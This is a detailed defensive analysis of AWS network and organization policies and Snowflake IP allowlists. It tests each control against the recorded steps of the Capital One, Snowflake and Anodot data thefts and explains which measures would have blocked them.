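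Removing the WAF role's permission to read the card applications would have blocked all three routes in the table. Rackspace argued in August 2019 that a firewall was unlikely to need access to a bucket with such contents. Removing the permission is the better fix for that role and takes less work than 700 network policies, but it required somebody at the bank to review the role and recognize the mistake. A network policy also blocks outsiders who hold the credentials of roles that nobody has reviewed, and a large bank is likely to have many such roles.

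## VPC endpoint policies and outbound filtering

A bucket policy that allows requests from a company's own network also allows requests from a thief inside that network. AWS customers can limit what the thief does next by writing a VPC endpoint policy and filtering outbound traffic from their servers.

According to AWS's *Control access to VPC endpoints using endpoint policies*, a customer can attach a policy to a VPC endpoint to control which identities can use it to reach an AWS service, which actions they can take, and on which resources. If the customer doesn't write one, AWS attaches a default policy that allows any identity to take any action on any resource. A company that sets up an endpoint without writing a policy therefore gets a private route to S3 with no new restrictions.

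An endpoint policy can't give a role any permission it lacks, and it doesn't override the other policies. If a role and a bucket belong to the same account, S3 serves a request that comes through the endpoint only under these conditions:

served ⇒ endpoint policy allows ∧ (role's permissions or bucket policy allow) ∧ no policy denies

For a request to S3's public endpoint, the first condition drops out.

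### Two policies that mention endpoints

A bucket policy can also name a VPC endpoint, using the aws:SourceVpce key, which causes a lot of confusion. Bucket policies and endpoint policies apply to different sets of requests. AWS's *Gateway endpoints for Amazon S3* has samples of both.

| | Bucket policy that names an endpoint | VPC endpoint policy |
|---|---|---|
| Attached to | One bucket | One VPC endpoint |
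| Requests it governs | Requests for that bucket, by any route | Requests through that endpoint, for any bucket |
| Typical rule | Refuse requests that did not come through this endpoint | Let through only requests for these buckets |
| Outsider reads the company's bucket with a stolen role | Refuses the read | Does not apply |
| Insider copies a file to a bucket of their own | Does not apply to the upload | Refuses the upload |

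A VPC endpoint policy applies only to requests that pass through the endpoint. A stranger elsewhere on the internet would reach a public bucket through S3's public endpoint, and S3 would never check the VPC endpoint policy. Blocking that access is the bucket policy's job, but some advice credits the endpoint policy with it. For example, *How to enforce VPC endpoint policies in AWS?*, from the security company Sola, claims that a well-written endpoint policy can stop unauthorized access "even if the bucket is publicly accessible".

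### Why an endpoint policy would not have stopped Thompson

Judging by the record, Thompson most likely sent her copy requests from a VPN directly to S3's public endpoint. The requests did not pass through a VPC endpoint, so no endpoint policy applied. She couldn't have used the bank's S3 gateway endpoint from Seattle without going through a machine inside the VPC, because AWS does not let customers extend a gateway endpoint's connections beyond the VPC.

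In the other reading, the requests passed through Capital One's own server. *A technical analysis of the Capital One cloud misconfiguration breach* (Stella, 2019), which the Cloud Security Alliance also published, reconstructs the attack this way. If it is correct and the server used a VPC endpoint, the endpoint policy would have applied to the requests. But a policy that allowed only the bank's identities and buckets would still have let the reads through, because the role and the buckets both belonged to the bank.

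Only a narrower endpoint policy would have blocked these requests. AWS's sample policies include one that limits an endpoint to a single bucket and another that limits it to a single role. If Capital One had run the firewall in its own VPC and limited that VPC's endpoint to the bucket for the firewall's logs, S3 would have denied any request relayed through the firewall to read the card applications. The bank could also have left the firewall's VPC off every bucket's list of known networks, but that would have required getting more than 700 bucket policies right instead of one endpoint policy.

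An endpoint policy limited to the log bucket would have worked whether or not the intruder changed the server's role, since it doesn't depend on which role the server holds. In a reply to Senator Wyden that Stella quotes, AWS blamed "permissions set by Capital One that were likely broader than intended", which suggests that the original role could already read the private buckets. There is therefore little reason to think that the intruder swapped a weak role for one that could read them, as Stella suggested might have happened.

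### Copying to a bucket the thief owns

Suppose a thief controls a server from which the company's applications normally read customer files. The bucket policy allows the thief's reads because they come from a known network and use a role with permission. A bucket in the thief's own AWS account is then a convenient place to send the files, because the server already has a route to S3.

AWS calls its defence against this a resource perimeter. Its main condition key, aws:ResourceOrgID, holds the identifier of the AWS organization that owns the requested resource. AWS combines it with aws:PrincipalOrgID, which identifies the caller's organization, in a sample endpoint policy:

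allow ⇔ caller's organization = mine ∧ resource's organization = mine

The two tests cover different attempts:

| Credentials used | Bucket requested | Result at the endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The company's role | The company's | Let through |
| The company's role | The thief's | Refused, because an outsider owns the bucket |
| The thief's own | The company's | Refused, because the caller is an outsider |
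| The thief's own | The thief's | Refused on both grounds |

The second row is possible because a bucket's owner can write a policy that allows uploads from another company's role. AWS gives the example of a developer who sets up a personal bucket to accept corporate credentials. The company could also block that upload with an organization-wide rule on its own identities, but that rule wouldn't cover the last row, where the thief brings credentials from an account the company doesn't control. The endpoint policy would, because it applies to anyone who uses the endpoint.

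AWS introduced aws:ResourceOrgID in 2022, so Capital One could not have used it. S3 endpoint policies were already available, however, and the bank could have listed its buckets by name in one. This would have been easy for a server that used a few buckets, but a list of all 700 would have exceeded the limit AWS currently sets unless the names followed a pattern that a wildcard could match. The limit is 20,480 characters, or about 29 per bucket. A policy usually lists a bucket twice, once for the bucket and once for its files, and the standard prefix takes up 13 characters each time, or 26 of the 29.

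Legitimate work needs exceptions here too. Servers may download software packages from buckets that AWS owns, and customers of SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, may load ready-made models from them. Partners may ask a company to deliver files to their buckets. For a partner's bucket, AWS recommends checking both its name and the account that owns it. Otherwise, if the partner deleted the bucket, a stranger could create a new one with the same name and receive the company's files.

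### Filtering other destinations

An endpoint policy controls only traffic to AWS services. To stop a server from uploading files to a file-sharing site or a rented machine, the company has to restrict the server's other routes out of the network.

The strictest option is to give the server no route to the internet. AWS's *Gateway endpoints* describes private subnets, which are sections of a VPC with no direct route to the internet. Servers there can still reach S3 through a gateway endpoint, so an application that needs only its database and its buckets can run without internet access.

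For servers that do need the internet, security groups, the firewall rules that AWS applies to individual servers, can restrict outgoing connections by address. AWS maintains a list of S3's addresses for these rules, but those addresses serve every customer's buckets in a region, so a rule that permits S3 permits the thief's bucket along with the company's. The address rule and the endpoint policy therefore work best together, because the endpoint policy excludes other people's buckets while the address rule excludes the rest of the internet.

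A proxy can filter by site name instead. The company makes its servers send web traffic through the proxy, which checks the name before opening a connection. The proxy usually doesn't need to decrypt the traffic, because the name appears in the connection request or in the opening message of the encrypted session. But a proxy that sees only this name can't reliably tell one S3 bucket from another, because S3 also accepts requests that put the bucket's name in the encrypted part.

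DNS filtering works one step earlier, when a program looks up a site's numeric address before connecting. A filtering DNS server doesn't return addresses for names the company hasn't approved. Malware that already has the numeric address can skip this lookup, so the company still needs a firewall.

In 2019, Capital One could have filtered outbound traffic with security groups, private subnets and its own proxies. AWS made filtering easier by adding a managed network firewall in 2020 and a DNS firewall in 2021. None of these tools would have stopped S3 from sending a file directly to Thompson's VPN address.

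Thompson also planted cryptocurrency-mining software on new servers, with the income going to her online wallet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions*. Mining programs normally have to exchange data with other machines on the internet, so an outbound filter could have cut them off if it had covered servers the company didn't know it was running.

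### The routes that remain open

A thief may not need to open an outgoing connection. A public web server has to reply to the people who contact it, and a firewall that blocks new outgoing connections normally lets those replies through. The WAF role's credentials left Capital One this way, in the server's reply to Thompson. If she had also relayed her bucket reads through the server, the files could have left by the same route, and a list of approved destinations would have made no difference. Limiting the volume of replies might have slowed her down, but fixing the application or restricting the data its role can read is more reliable.

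A thief can send stolen data to an approved destination if it accepts uploads. Thompson posted her list of the bank's buckets on GitHub, a site that many companies' developers need for their work. A proxy that approves sites by name can't distinguish a developer's upload to the company's GitHub account from a thief's upload to a personal one. The same problem arises within AWS. A partner's bucket is a legitimate destination, but the partner may have weaker security, and AWS notes that some of its services write data to buckets the customer doesn't own.

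The thief can also choose a bucket in another region. The upload then bypasses the endpoint and its policy if the server has another route out. AWS suggests blocking such requests at a proxy, which can read the region from the hostname, or sending them through an endpoint in the destination region. A private subnet with no other route out also blocks the upload.

A customer can also transfer data without uploading it, by changing the settings of a snapshot, a saved copy of a disk or database, to share it with another AWS account. The customer owns the snapshot, so the request satisfies aws:ResourceOrgID even though it gives an outsider access. AWS recommends denying the sharing action to everyone except a few privileged roles, or detecting the change and reversing it. Reversing it helps only if the outsider hasn't yet copied the snapshot.

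Some AWS services don't support endpoint policies, and their endpoints allow full access. In June 2019, AWS (2019) listed 12 services and interfaces that supported these policies on interface endpoints, which give a service a private address inside the VPC. S3 was not on that list because its gateway endpoints already supported them. A company that had restricted its private route to S3 might therefore still have had an unrestricted one to another service.

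### Logs of endpoint traffic

AWS acknowledges that until recently it had no built-in way to log the requests an endpoint policy denied, or to detect outside credentials at an endpoint. Customers often had to build their own systems to decrypt and inspect the traffic.

AWS closed this gap in stages with a CloudTrail feature called network activity events. The preview, announced on 25 September 2024, covered four services but not S3 (AWS, 2024). AWS added S3 when the feature became generally available on 14 February 2025 (AWS, 2025). The feature was therefore not available for S3 during the 2019 Capital One theft or the Snowflake thefts.

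The logs are most useful against a thief who is already inside the network. If someone on a company server tries to upload files to a personal bucket and the endpoint policy blocks the request, the company can see the attempt in the logs and investigate the server. It must turn on logging for each service and pay extra, according to AWS's *Logging network activity events*. It can reduce the volume by recording only denied requests, but the logs would then not show a thief who used a permitted destination. AWS added another filter on 20 July 2026, which Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "UserIdentity Filtering" Feature in CloudTrail Network Activity Events* (2026) tested by excluding events from one role's sessions. This reduces the events logged from a busy application, but it would also hide a thief who had stolen that role's credentials.

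AWS says in its announcement that customers can determine whether "an actor outside of your data perimeter" is trying to reach their S3 data. This is true only for actors who use the customer's VPC endpoint. Requests sent straight to S3's public endpoint, as Thompson's probably were, would not appear in these logs. A company has to look for them in its ordinary request logs, where Capital One eventually found hers.

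## Organization-wide policies on identities and resources

Large companies usually spread their cloud systems over many AWS accounts, so a rule that each team must install itself will be missing somewhere. Through AWS Organizations, the service that groups a company's accounts, a central security team can attach a policy to one account, a group of accounts (an organizational unit), or all of them. A service control policy (SCP) limits what the identities in those accounts can do. A resource control policy (RCP) limits what anyone can do to the resources in them. Today, one RCP could cover all of Capital One's 700 or so buckets, and one SCP could confine the WAF role to the bank's networks, but AWS supported neither use on the day the data was copied.

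### What each policy limits

Neither kind of policy grants access. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, what an identity can do is the overlap between the limits and the ordinary permissions:

effective permissions = allowed by SCPs ∩ allowed by RCPs ∩ granted by the role's or the resource's own policies

An administrator inside the account can't undo these limits. If an SCP denies an action, a role with full administrator permissions still can't take it. An RCP restricts a bucket in the same way, even if its owner has written a policy that opens it to everyone.

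The table compares how the two kinds of policy apply to the same requests.

| Request | SCP on the bank's accounts | RCP on the bank's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's role reads the bank's bucket | Applies | Applies |
| The bank's role writes to a thief's bucket | Applies | Does not apply |
| An outsider's own identity reads the bank's bucket | Does not apply | Applies |
| The bank's role lists the names of all the account's buckets | Applies | Does not apply |

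The last row follows from a rule in AWS's *Resource control policies (RCPs)*. AWS checks an RCP against the resource a request needs authorization for, such as a file. A request to list every bucket in an account doesn't specify a resource, so AWS has nothing to check the RCP against.

SCPs and RCPs have the same two main exemptions. Neither applies to service-linked roles, which AWS services need for their own work, or to the management account, from which a company runs its organization. SCPs don't restrict that account's users and roles, and RCPs don't cover its resources, so neither would protect customer files kept there.

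The public record doesn't describe how Capital One had divided its accounts, but the WAF role probably belonged to the account that held the 700 buckets, because the List Buckets command returns only the buckets in the caller's own account. If that was a member account, an SCP could have limited the role and an RCP could have limited access to the buckets.

### Three days too late

Capital One could not have used an SCP to tie the WAF role to known networks when the data was copied on 22 March 2019. SCPs could then allow or deny whole actions but could not test where a request came from. AWS (2019) announced support for conditions in SCPs on 25 March, three days after the copying and 27 days before the bucket listing of 21 April. A table in AWS's *How to use service control policies to set permission guardrails across accounts*, published with the change, lists conditions as new and allowed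 only in deny statements.

The margin is only three days, but the 22 March date for the copying is firmer than the prosecutors' "on or about" suggests. Martini took it from the bank's logs, which showed the WAF role opening one of the stolen files only on that day. A small error would hardly matter, because a large bank could not have tested and rolled out an SCP in a few days. AWS strongly recommends against attaching an SCP to a whole organization without thorough testing, and suggests moving accounts under it one at a time or in small groups.

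The U.S. Attorney's Office charged Thompson with intrusions on specific dates against five other victims. Three of the intrusions took place between 5 and 12 March, before the new SCPs. The other two were on 28 March, against a company that provides learning technology to universities, and on 5 April, against a telecommunications group outside the United States. Those two victims could in principle have used a network condition in an SCP, though the first would have had only three days to set it up.

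Capital One could have had the same protection on 22 March from a policy on the role itself. AWS presented the new SCP features as controls that customers already had in their ordinary permission policies. If the WAF role's policy had denied every action from outside the bank's networks, AWS would have refused both the listing and the copying. A permissions boundary, a separate policy that caps what one role or user can do, could also have blocked both. Boundaries, which AWS introduced in 2018, suit companies whose application teams write their own roles' permissions, because a central team can keep control of the cap. A bucket policy would have blocked the copying but not the listing.

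The bank would have had to apply each of these role by role or bucket by bucket. An overlooked role would have had no network condition and no boundary.

Even an SCP of the older kind could have hindered Thompson on 22 March by denying everyone in the account permission to list buckets. She ran the list command several times that day, and without it she would have had to guess the bucket names or find them elsewhere. The bank's administrators would have lost the command too, but that would probably have been a bearable nuisance. Denying reads to everyone was not an option, because every application in the account would have lost access to its data.

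### An SCP tested on the recorded requests

Suppose Capital One had an SCP that denied the WAF role every S3 action from outside the bank's networks. It would use the same address and VPC tests as the bucket policy examined earlier.

| Request (2019) | Result under the SCP | Available on that date? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March: attempt from an IPredator address | Denied if it used one of the bank's roles; Martini names no identity | No |
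| By 22 March: theft of the role's credentials | Does not apply: the command went to the bank's server, not to S3 | No |
| 22 March: List Buckets from Tor | Denied | No |
| 22 March: Sync from an IPredator address | Denied | No |
| 21 April: List Buckets from an IPredator address | Denied | Yes |

The SCP would also have denied the Sync commands whose addresses Martini doesn't give, if Thompson sent them directly. If she relayed them through the bank's server and a permitted endpoint, neither the SCP nor a bucket policy would have blocked them.

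So the listing of 21 April is the only recorded request that Capital One could have blocked with a network condition in an SCP, and the data had already been stolen by then. Blocking the request might have delayed the discovery of the theft, because the listing was apparently the source of the file that Thompson posted on GitHub, which led an outsider to alert the bank in July. The blocked request would have appeared in the bank's logs, but nobody had acted on the unusual entries from March.

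A new rule during those 27 days would have been more useful against another round of copying, since the firewall was still open. Capital One would have had to think of it largely on its own. AWS's launch post suggested using SCPs to limit regions and server types, require multi-factor authentication, and protect an administrator's role, but it didn't suggest limiting networks.

### Whether anyone would have tagged the firewall's role

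An SCP can cover every role in an account, including those that nobody has reviewed. This is its main advantage over a policy on a single role. Customers lose much of that advantage if they follow AWS's advice to apply network rules only to high-risk identities, which they mark with the tag dp:include:network. AWS explains this advice using the example of Glue, its data-preparation service. A Glue job can run inside a customer's VPC, but Glue sets up the job's network connections from AWS's own network, using the customer's role. An SCP that confined every role to the customer's networks could therefore stop the job from starting.

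The WAF role would probably have qualified. Its credentials were on an internet-facing server, and the firewall was unlikely to depend on an AWS service using its role from elsewhere, so the rule would have broken little.

AWS's example of a high-risk identity, however, involves a developer with command-line access to the server. A security team thinking of developers could easily overlook a firewall, which looks like a protection rather than a risk. The team is also supposed to consider other safeguards, and it might have counted the firewall as one.

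Whether the WAF role would have been tagged probably depends on how the bank chose which roles to tag. If staff had judged each role separately, they could have made the same mistake with the tag as with the permissions, which is plausible given the OCC's criticism of the bank's risk assessment. A script that tagged every role attached to a server would have been safer, because it would have included the WAF role even though nobody had noticed what that role could read.

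Whichever method a customer uses, the tags need protection, because a thief who can edit roles could remove one. AWS tells customers to restrict such changes with another SCP. Customers should also be careful when copying AWS's samples, because the first SCP in its guidance incorrectly nests the tag test inside another condition. The second SCP places the test correctly.

### Tying credentials to the machine's network

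Two condition keys record the VPC and private address of the server to which AWS issued the credentials, so customers can now cover server roles without tagging each one. AWS introduced the keys on 6 March 2023 (*IAM Roles for Amazon EC2 now provide Credential Control Properties*, 2023). Customers previously had to write their VPC identifiers or addresses into each policy, which could mean a different policy for each role.

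AWS's *How to use policies to restrict where EC2 instance credentials can be* used from explains how to put the keys in an SCP. The policy compares the place where the credentials originated with the place where somebody is using them:

deny ⇔ issued to a server ∧ (VPC of issue ≠ VPC of request ∨ address of issue ≠ address of request) ∧ no exception applies

When Thompson sent the WAF role's requests to S3's public endpoint, the requests included the VPC where the credentials were issued but no VPC from which they were sent. The two would not have matched, so AWS would have denied both the listing and the copying. The address test also protects against a thief who moves the credentials to another machine in the same VPC. AWS warns against using it alone because separate networks often reuse the same private addresses.

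The policy identifies server roles by checking whether AWS issued the credentials to a server. In AWS's sample, the rule covers these roles unless a tag exempts them. If somebody forgets the tag, an application may break, but the role stays protected. This is much safer than requiring a tag for protection when nobody has examined a role closely, as seems to have been the case at Capital One.

The drawback is that the SCP denies every server request that doesn't go through a VPC endpoint, so a company must have an endpoint for each AWS service its servers use or exempt that service's actions from the rule. A server that reads a bucket in another region, for instance, would need another private route or an exemption. A company with many old applications could spend months finding such cases.

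### RCPs and the keys that followed

AWS released RCPs in November 2024. One Cloud Please's *Resource Control Policies* (2024), a post on an independent blog, reported that they covered five services at launch, including S3. An RCP with a network condition would have blocked the copying from IPredator for every bucket in the bank's member accounts, without the bank having to write 700 correct bucket policies. It would have applied to the WAF role even without an inclusion tag. Stopping the listing would still have required a limit on the role.

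Turning on RCPs changes nothing by itself, because AWS first attaches a policy that allows everything. The customer then has to choose which services to restrict. One Cloud Please noted that an RCP can't apply to all services with a single wildcard, so existing policies don't automatically cover services that AWS adds later. By October 2026, AWS's documentation for its European cloud listed more than 60 supported services, but not EC2 or RDS, Amazon's managed database service. An RCP therefore can't prevent a thief from sharing a disk or database snapshot with another account.

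Policies were also limited in size, to five kilobytes each according to One Cloud Please. A VPC identifier with its usual punctuation takes up 24 characters, so a list of a little over 200 VPCs would fill a policy. AWS (2025) removed the need for such lists on 29 August, when it introduced the organization-wide key aws:VpceOrgID and two narrower keys, one for a single account and one for an organizational unit.

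The narrower keys could also have blocked requests relayed through the firewall. The key aws:VpceOrgPaths identifies the organizational unit that owns the endpoint, so a company can write an RCP that admits requests to its customer data only from the unit where its data applications run. If the firewall's VPC is in another unit, S3 refuses a read that comes through the firewall's endpoint, even though the company owns that endpoint. Capital One would first have had to separate the firewall from the data, and the bucket listing suggests that at least the role shared an account with the data. AWS's *Use scalable controls to help prevent access from unexpected networks* warns that not every service supports these keys, and that enforcing them on one that doesn't may lock developers out of it.

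Two more additions in 2025 would have made no difference to Thompson's requests. On 19 September, AWS (2025) gave SCPs the full policy language, which let customers attach conditions to statements that allow as well as those that deny. Customers can now write shorter and more precise policies, but a network rule needs only a conditional denial, which SCPs had supported since March 2019. On 19 November, AWS (2025) added aws:SourceVpcArn, which holds the full name of the VPC whose endpoint carried the request and lets customers accept private connections only from particular regions. Thompson's direct requests didn't come through a VPC endpoint, so the older keys could already have excluded them.

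The full name removes an ambiguity in AWS's advice. AWS described VPC identifiers as globally unique in its 2023 post on server credentials, but in its current guidance it warns that the same identifier might exist in more than one region and tells customers to check the region as well. Such a duplicate is improbable, and a thief could hardly create one deliberately.

In the most recent change, AWS (2026) announced on 16 June 2026 that customers could use RCPs to block sign-ins from outside expected networks to the AWS Management Console, the website through which staff manage their accounts. The restriction is off by default, according to AWS's *Controlling console access with resource-based policies and resource control policies*. It would not have blocked any step of the 2019 theft, because Thompson sent commands to S3 with a role's credentials and didn't need to sign in to the console.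 AWS's *Expected networks* explains that these rules don't limit what a session can reach after sign-in. They are useful against a thief who has an employee's password, as the Snowflake thieves did.

### How many organizations use these policies

The available figures cover data perimeters in general. Datadog (2025), which sells cloud monitoring and security software, found that 40% of organizations in a sample of thousands were using them. The sample included Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud customers. SecurityBrief Australia, reporting the same research, said that the most common methods were the two older tools, S3 bucket policies and VPC endpoint policies, and that 86% of companies ran several accounts within an AWS organization. Such companies can use SCPs and RCPs if they have enabled all of the organization's features, but the 86% figure doesn't show how many have done so or how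 many have written a network condition.

The 40% also does not measure how much data the policies protect. A company that restricts only a few buckets is using a data perimeter, but a thief with a role like Capital One's could still copy from any other bucket the role can read.

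## Snowflake IP allowlists

AWS customers can restrict source networks with policies on buckets, roles or whole organizations. Snowflake customers mainly rely on network policies, often called IP allowlists.

### How a network policy works

By default, Snowflake accepts connections from any computer, according to its *Controlling network traffic with network policies*. An administrator can restrict access by creating a network policy with an allowed list and a blocked list. The lists contain network rules, which are named groups of addresses or private endpoints. One rule might hold the addresses of a company's European offices. Older policies, which contain plain lists of addresses, still work.

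For ordinary internet addresses, the test is simple:

admitted ⇔ address on the allowed list ∧ address not on the blocked list

Once the allowed list contains an IPv4 address, Snowflake refuses every IPv4 address not on the list. Customers therefore need the blocked list only for exceptions, such as blocking one machine within an office's allowed range.

A rule that names a VPC endpoint controls private connections but has no effect on requests from the public internet. A customer that lists only its endpoint also has to put all public addresses on the blocked list to keep out a thief on a commercial VPN.

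A policy takes effect only when an administrator activates it for the whole account, for one user, or for a security integration, which is a configured connection that other software uses to sign in. The most specific policy takes precedence, so a user's policy overrides the account's, and an integration's policy overrides both.

In Snowflake, a user-level policy replaces the account-level policy for that user, so it can loosen the rules as well as tighten them. In AWS, by contrast, a denial in any policy is final. If a Snowflake account allows only the head office's IP addresses but one analyst has a policy that allows every address, the analyst's password works from anywhere, and an auditor who reads only the account-level policy won't notice.

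Snowflake makes it harder for administrators to lock themselves out than S3 does. It returns an error if they try to activate an account-level policy that excludes their current IP address. Snowflake's support staff can also suspend a policy for one user for a set number of minutes, which customers can't do themselves.

### Checks after login

After a user logs in, Snowflake gives their software a token that lets it send further requests without the password. If Snowflake checked IP addresses only at login, a thief could copy a token from a machine at an allowed address and use it from anywhere.

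The documentation indicates that Snowflake also checks requests made after login. It describes the policy as a test of each request's origin, and says that when an administrator activates a policy, users already logged in from a blocked network can't run more queries. It doesn't specify what happens when a session moves from an allowed address to a blocked one. The same check should refuse the later requests, but a customer that depends on this should test it.

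The 2024 thieves used tokens to keep their access, according to *Supply chain-driven data theft in SaaS* (Cardiet, 2026). Cardiet, a researcher at the security company Vectra, quotes a message from an online account that she attributes to Connor Moucka, one of the two men charged with the thefts. The writer boasted that he could still run commands because he had the "masterToken" for every account. She says he had learned from public documentation how the tokens behaved, and that they kept working after customers had secured the accounts.

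Snowflake's guidance at the time described a similar problem for customers who had turned on a setting that let software reconnect with a stored ID token. The Stack's *Snowflake warns over “rapeflake” data breaches* reported that Snowflake advised these customers to keep a compromised user disabled for six hours. Otherwise, an intruder might open a new session with an old token, even after a password reset or the introduction of multi-factor authentication. The US health department, HHS, repeated the warning in an alert.

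The Stack also reported a more serious claim by a hacker, who told the security company Hudson Rock that he had used a Snowflake employee's stolen login to generate session tokens for customers' accounts. Snowflake denied this, The Stack could not verify it, and Hudson Rock deleted its post about the claim. Mandiant also found that every incident it handled began with a customer's own credentials, which counts against the hacker's account.

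An allowlist is useful against stolen tokens because it blocks connections by IP address, however the thief got the session. If a customer had discovered an intruder on a Mullvad address in May 2024 and activated a policy that admitted only its offices, Snowflake should have refused the intruder's next query, which a password reset might not have stopped. This assumes that in 2024 the feature treated users who were already logged in the way Snowflake's current documentation describes.

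### The 2024 logins against an account-level list

Customers could have set up allowlists well before the thefts. In November 2021, the data consultancy InterWorks (2021) described account-level and user-level policies and explained that a user's policy takes precedence over the account's.

The thieves mostly connected through commercial VPN services. A customer that allowed connections only from its offices and its own VPN would have had no reason to list those services, so Snowflake would have refused a login from them even with the correct password. The thieves then could not have run the queries that copied the tables.

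The three weaknesses that Mandiant found the affected accounts had in common amount to the conditions for logging in with a stolen password:

login succeeds ⇔ password still valid ∧ no second factor required ∧ address admitted

If this is right, changing any one of the three would have stopped the login. Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer for consulting, told TechTarget that a combination of factors contributed to the thefts, which fits the formula.

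Mandiant found that allowlists were missing wherever the thieves succeeded, but that doesn't prove the formula. If hardly any Snowflake customers used allowlists in 2024, almost all the victims would have lacked one even if allowlists made no difference. To measure how well allowlists work, we would need to know how many of the other customers had one, or how many logins with stolen passwords Snowflake blocked because of their IP address. The three factors also occurred together, so we can't tell from these cases what each one contributed.

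The case for allowlists therefore rests on how Snowflake checks addresses and where the thieves connected from. Both are good evidence, because Snowflake's check doesn't depend on the password and Mandiant named the VPN services the thieves used.

The number of victims is uncertain. About 165 organizations was originally the number notified, but prosecutors now use it for the number compromised, according to The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026). The prosecutors' announcement also gives the figure as "over 150". Moucka pleaded guilty in August 2026, so the trial listed for October will not reveal individual customers' login records. His co-defendant, John Binns, was not in US custody at the time.

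To get past the allowlists, the thieves would have had to connect from an address on each customer's list, perhaps by taking control of an employee's computer. A stolen password doesn't give a thief that control. At least 79.7% of the accounts the thieves used had earlier credential exposure, and some of the passwords came from infections in 2020, so many of the infected machines were probably out of use or clean by 2024. The thieves would have found it much easier to move on to a customer without an allowlist.

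An account-level allowlist alone would very probably have stopped the typical login in the 2024 thefts, provided no exception covered the user whose password the thieves had.

Snowflake has since focused on multi-factor authentication, while network policies are still optional. In June 2024 it was planning to require customers to adopt advanced controls such as multi-factor authentication "or network policies", according to an article that Vulners reproduced. It has enforced multi-factor authentication by default for people using accounts created since October 2024. The last phase, which blocks passwords as the only factor for remaining users, was due to run from August to October 2026, according to The Hacker News, with trial and reader accounts exempt.

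### Contractors, travelling staff and lists that are too wide

Contractors' home computers are the most awkward case, because Mandiant traced some of the stolen passwords to them. According to Computer Weekly, Carmakal said the infected machines were often personal computers.

An infostealer gives the thief a contractor's password but not the contractor's network address. If a company admits the contractor's home address, Snowflake still refuses a login from a commercial VPN. But internet providers often change home addresses, so the company has to keep updating the list. To avoid this, it might admit the provider's whole range, which still excludes most thieves. Or it might give the contractor a user-level policy that admits every address, which removes the protection from one of the users most likely to need it.

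Staff who travel have the same problem every day. The usual solution is to send their traffic through a machine with a fixed address. Twingate, which sells remote-access software, describes one version in its documentation. The customer adds the addresses of Twingate's connectors to its Snowflake allowlist, and staff can run queries only when their traffic passes through a connector.

The login to that relay then matters as much as the Snowflake password. If a contractor saved both passwords in a browser, an infostealer could take them, and the thief could connect from an allowlisted address. The company needs multi-factor authentication on the relay, but it can set this up once for every service behind the relay.

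Analytics vendors read a customer's tables to produce reports or alerts, usually by logging in with a service account, which is a user account for a program. InterWorks noted in 2021 that these vendors' platforms increasingly ran in the cloud. The customer has to allowlist the IP addresses of the vendor's servers, but other people may be able to send requests from the same addresses.

If the customer adds the vendor's IP addresses to the account-level list, every user's password works from the vendor's servers. A thief might then sign up for the same analytics product, enter an employee's stolen password, and have the vendor's servers log in. If the customer instead puts the addresses in a policy attached to the vendor's user, only that user can log in from them. Tenable's *3.2 Ensure that user-level network policies have been configured for service accounts* recommends the user-level policy.

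Even a user-level policy is weak if the vendor has no fixed addresses. The customer may have to allow a cloud provider's large address range, and anyone can rent a server in that range. The 2024 thieves were already using rented servers. A customer can avoid this problem by choosing a vendor that uses its own addresses or connects through a private endpoint.

Some of the 2024 victims may have had allowlists that were too broad. iTnews' *Mandiant finds "significant volume" of data stolen from Snowflake environments* said that victims typically had one or more of several weaknesses, including "overly permissive network rules". This is consistent with Mandiant's statement that the victims had no rules limiting access to trusted locations, since a list that admits every address doesn't limit access. So "no allowlist" might cover both customers who never made a list and customers whose list was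 useless.

In a guide to searching Snowflake's logs for intruders, Mandiant (2024) left IP addresses out of some searches because most customers' logs contained so many that the results became unmanageable. An administrator who has to approve each of those addresses will be tempted to admit large ranges instead, which makes the allowlist too wide.

Snowflake's *Network policy advisor* states that network policies can be difficult to design correctly. It describes a tool that proposes a policy based on past connections, then simulates the effect before the administrator activates it, which should prevent many accidental lockouts. But if a thief has already been logging in, the past connections include the thief's, so someone still has to check whose addresses they are.

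Snowflake also offers protection against known malicious addresses, as well as ingress policies that can check attributes such as client software, location and authentication method. These controls could help a customer that needs a wide allowlist. However, Snowflake might not treat a commercial VPN's addresses as malicious, because the VPN has many legitimate users.

### The Anodot thefts of 2026

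In April 2026, thieves took data from more than a dozen companies using authentication tokens stolen from Anodot, an Israeli analytics vendor. Anodot monitors its customers' business data and used the tokens to connect to their accounts. RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* (2026), a bulletin from a security-sharing group for retailers and hotels, says that most of the thefts targeted Snowflake customers.

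According to Cardiet, Anodot reported broad outages in its connections to Snowflake and two Amazon services on 4 April. News of the thefts broke three days later. A group calling itself ShinyHunters, a name that several extortion teams appear to share, claimed responsibility.

The public learned about the victims gradually:

- Rockstar Games confirmed that someone had accessed a limited amount of company information through a third party. ShinyHunters claimed 78.6 million records from its Snowflake account, which Reuters could not verify, according to Vicens (2026), in *Millions of Rockstar Games business records stolen, hacking group says*.
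- Vimeo, the video-hosting company, confirmed a breach affecting about 119,000 users. ThaiCERT's *Vimeo Confirms Data Breach Affecting 119,000 Users* (2026) says the thieves allegedly reached its data in both Snowflake and BigQuery, Google's rival data warehouse.
- Zara's parent company, Inditex, was affected through a "former technology provider", which National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #491* (2026) identifies as Anodot. The thieves claimed 197,000 e-mail addresses along with order data.

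Cardiet argues that the standard advice from 2024 (multi-factor authentication, changing stolen passwords, and allowlists) is still correct, but that these measures "no longer cover this access path". Her reasons for the first two are that a service token doesn't carry a second factor and that only the vendor can replace it. She gives no reason why an allowlist would fail, and Vectra sells the kind of monitoring she recommends instead.

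Whether an allowlist would have worked depends on where the thieves used the tokens. The table compares two ways of giving a vendor access. In both, the customer's offices are on the account-level list and the vendor has fixed IP addresses that nobody else can use.

| Request | Vendor's addresses on the account-level list | Vendor's addresses only in a policy for the vendor's user |
|---|---|---|
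| Vendor's token, used from the thief's own server | Refused | Refused |
| Vendor's token, used from the vendor's systems | Admitted | Admitted |
| Employee's stolen password, used from a commercial VPN | Refused | Refused |
| Employee's stolen password, used from the vendor's systems | Admitted | Refused |

Cardiet's claim is therefore right if the thieves ran their queries from Anodot's systems, but too strong if they copied the tokens and used them elsewhere. Snowflake, Rockstar, Vimeo and Inditex have not said publicly which of these happened.

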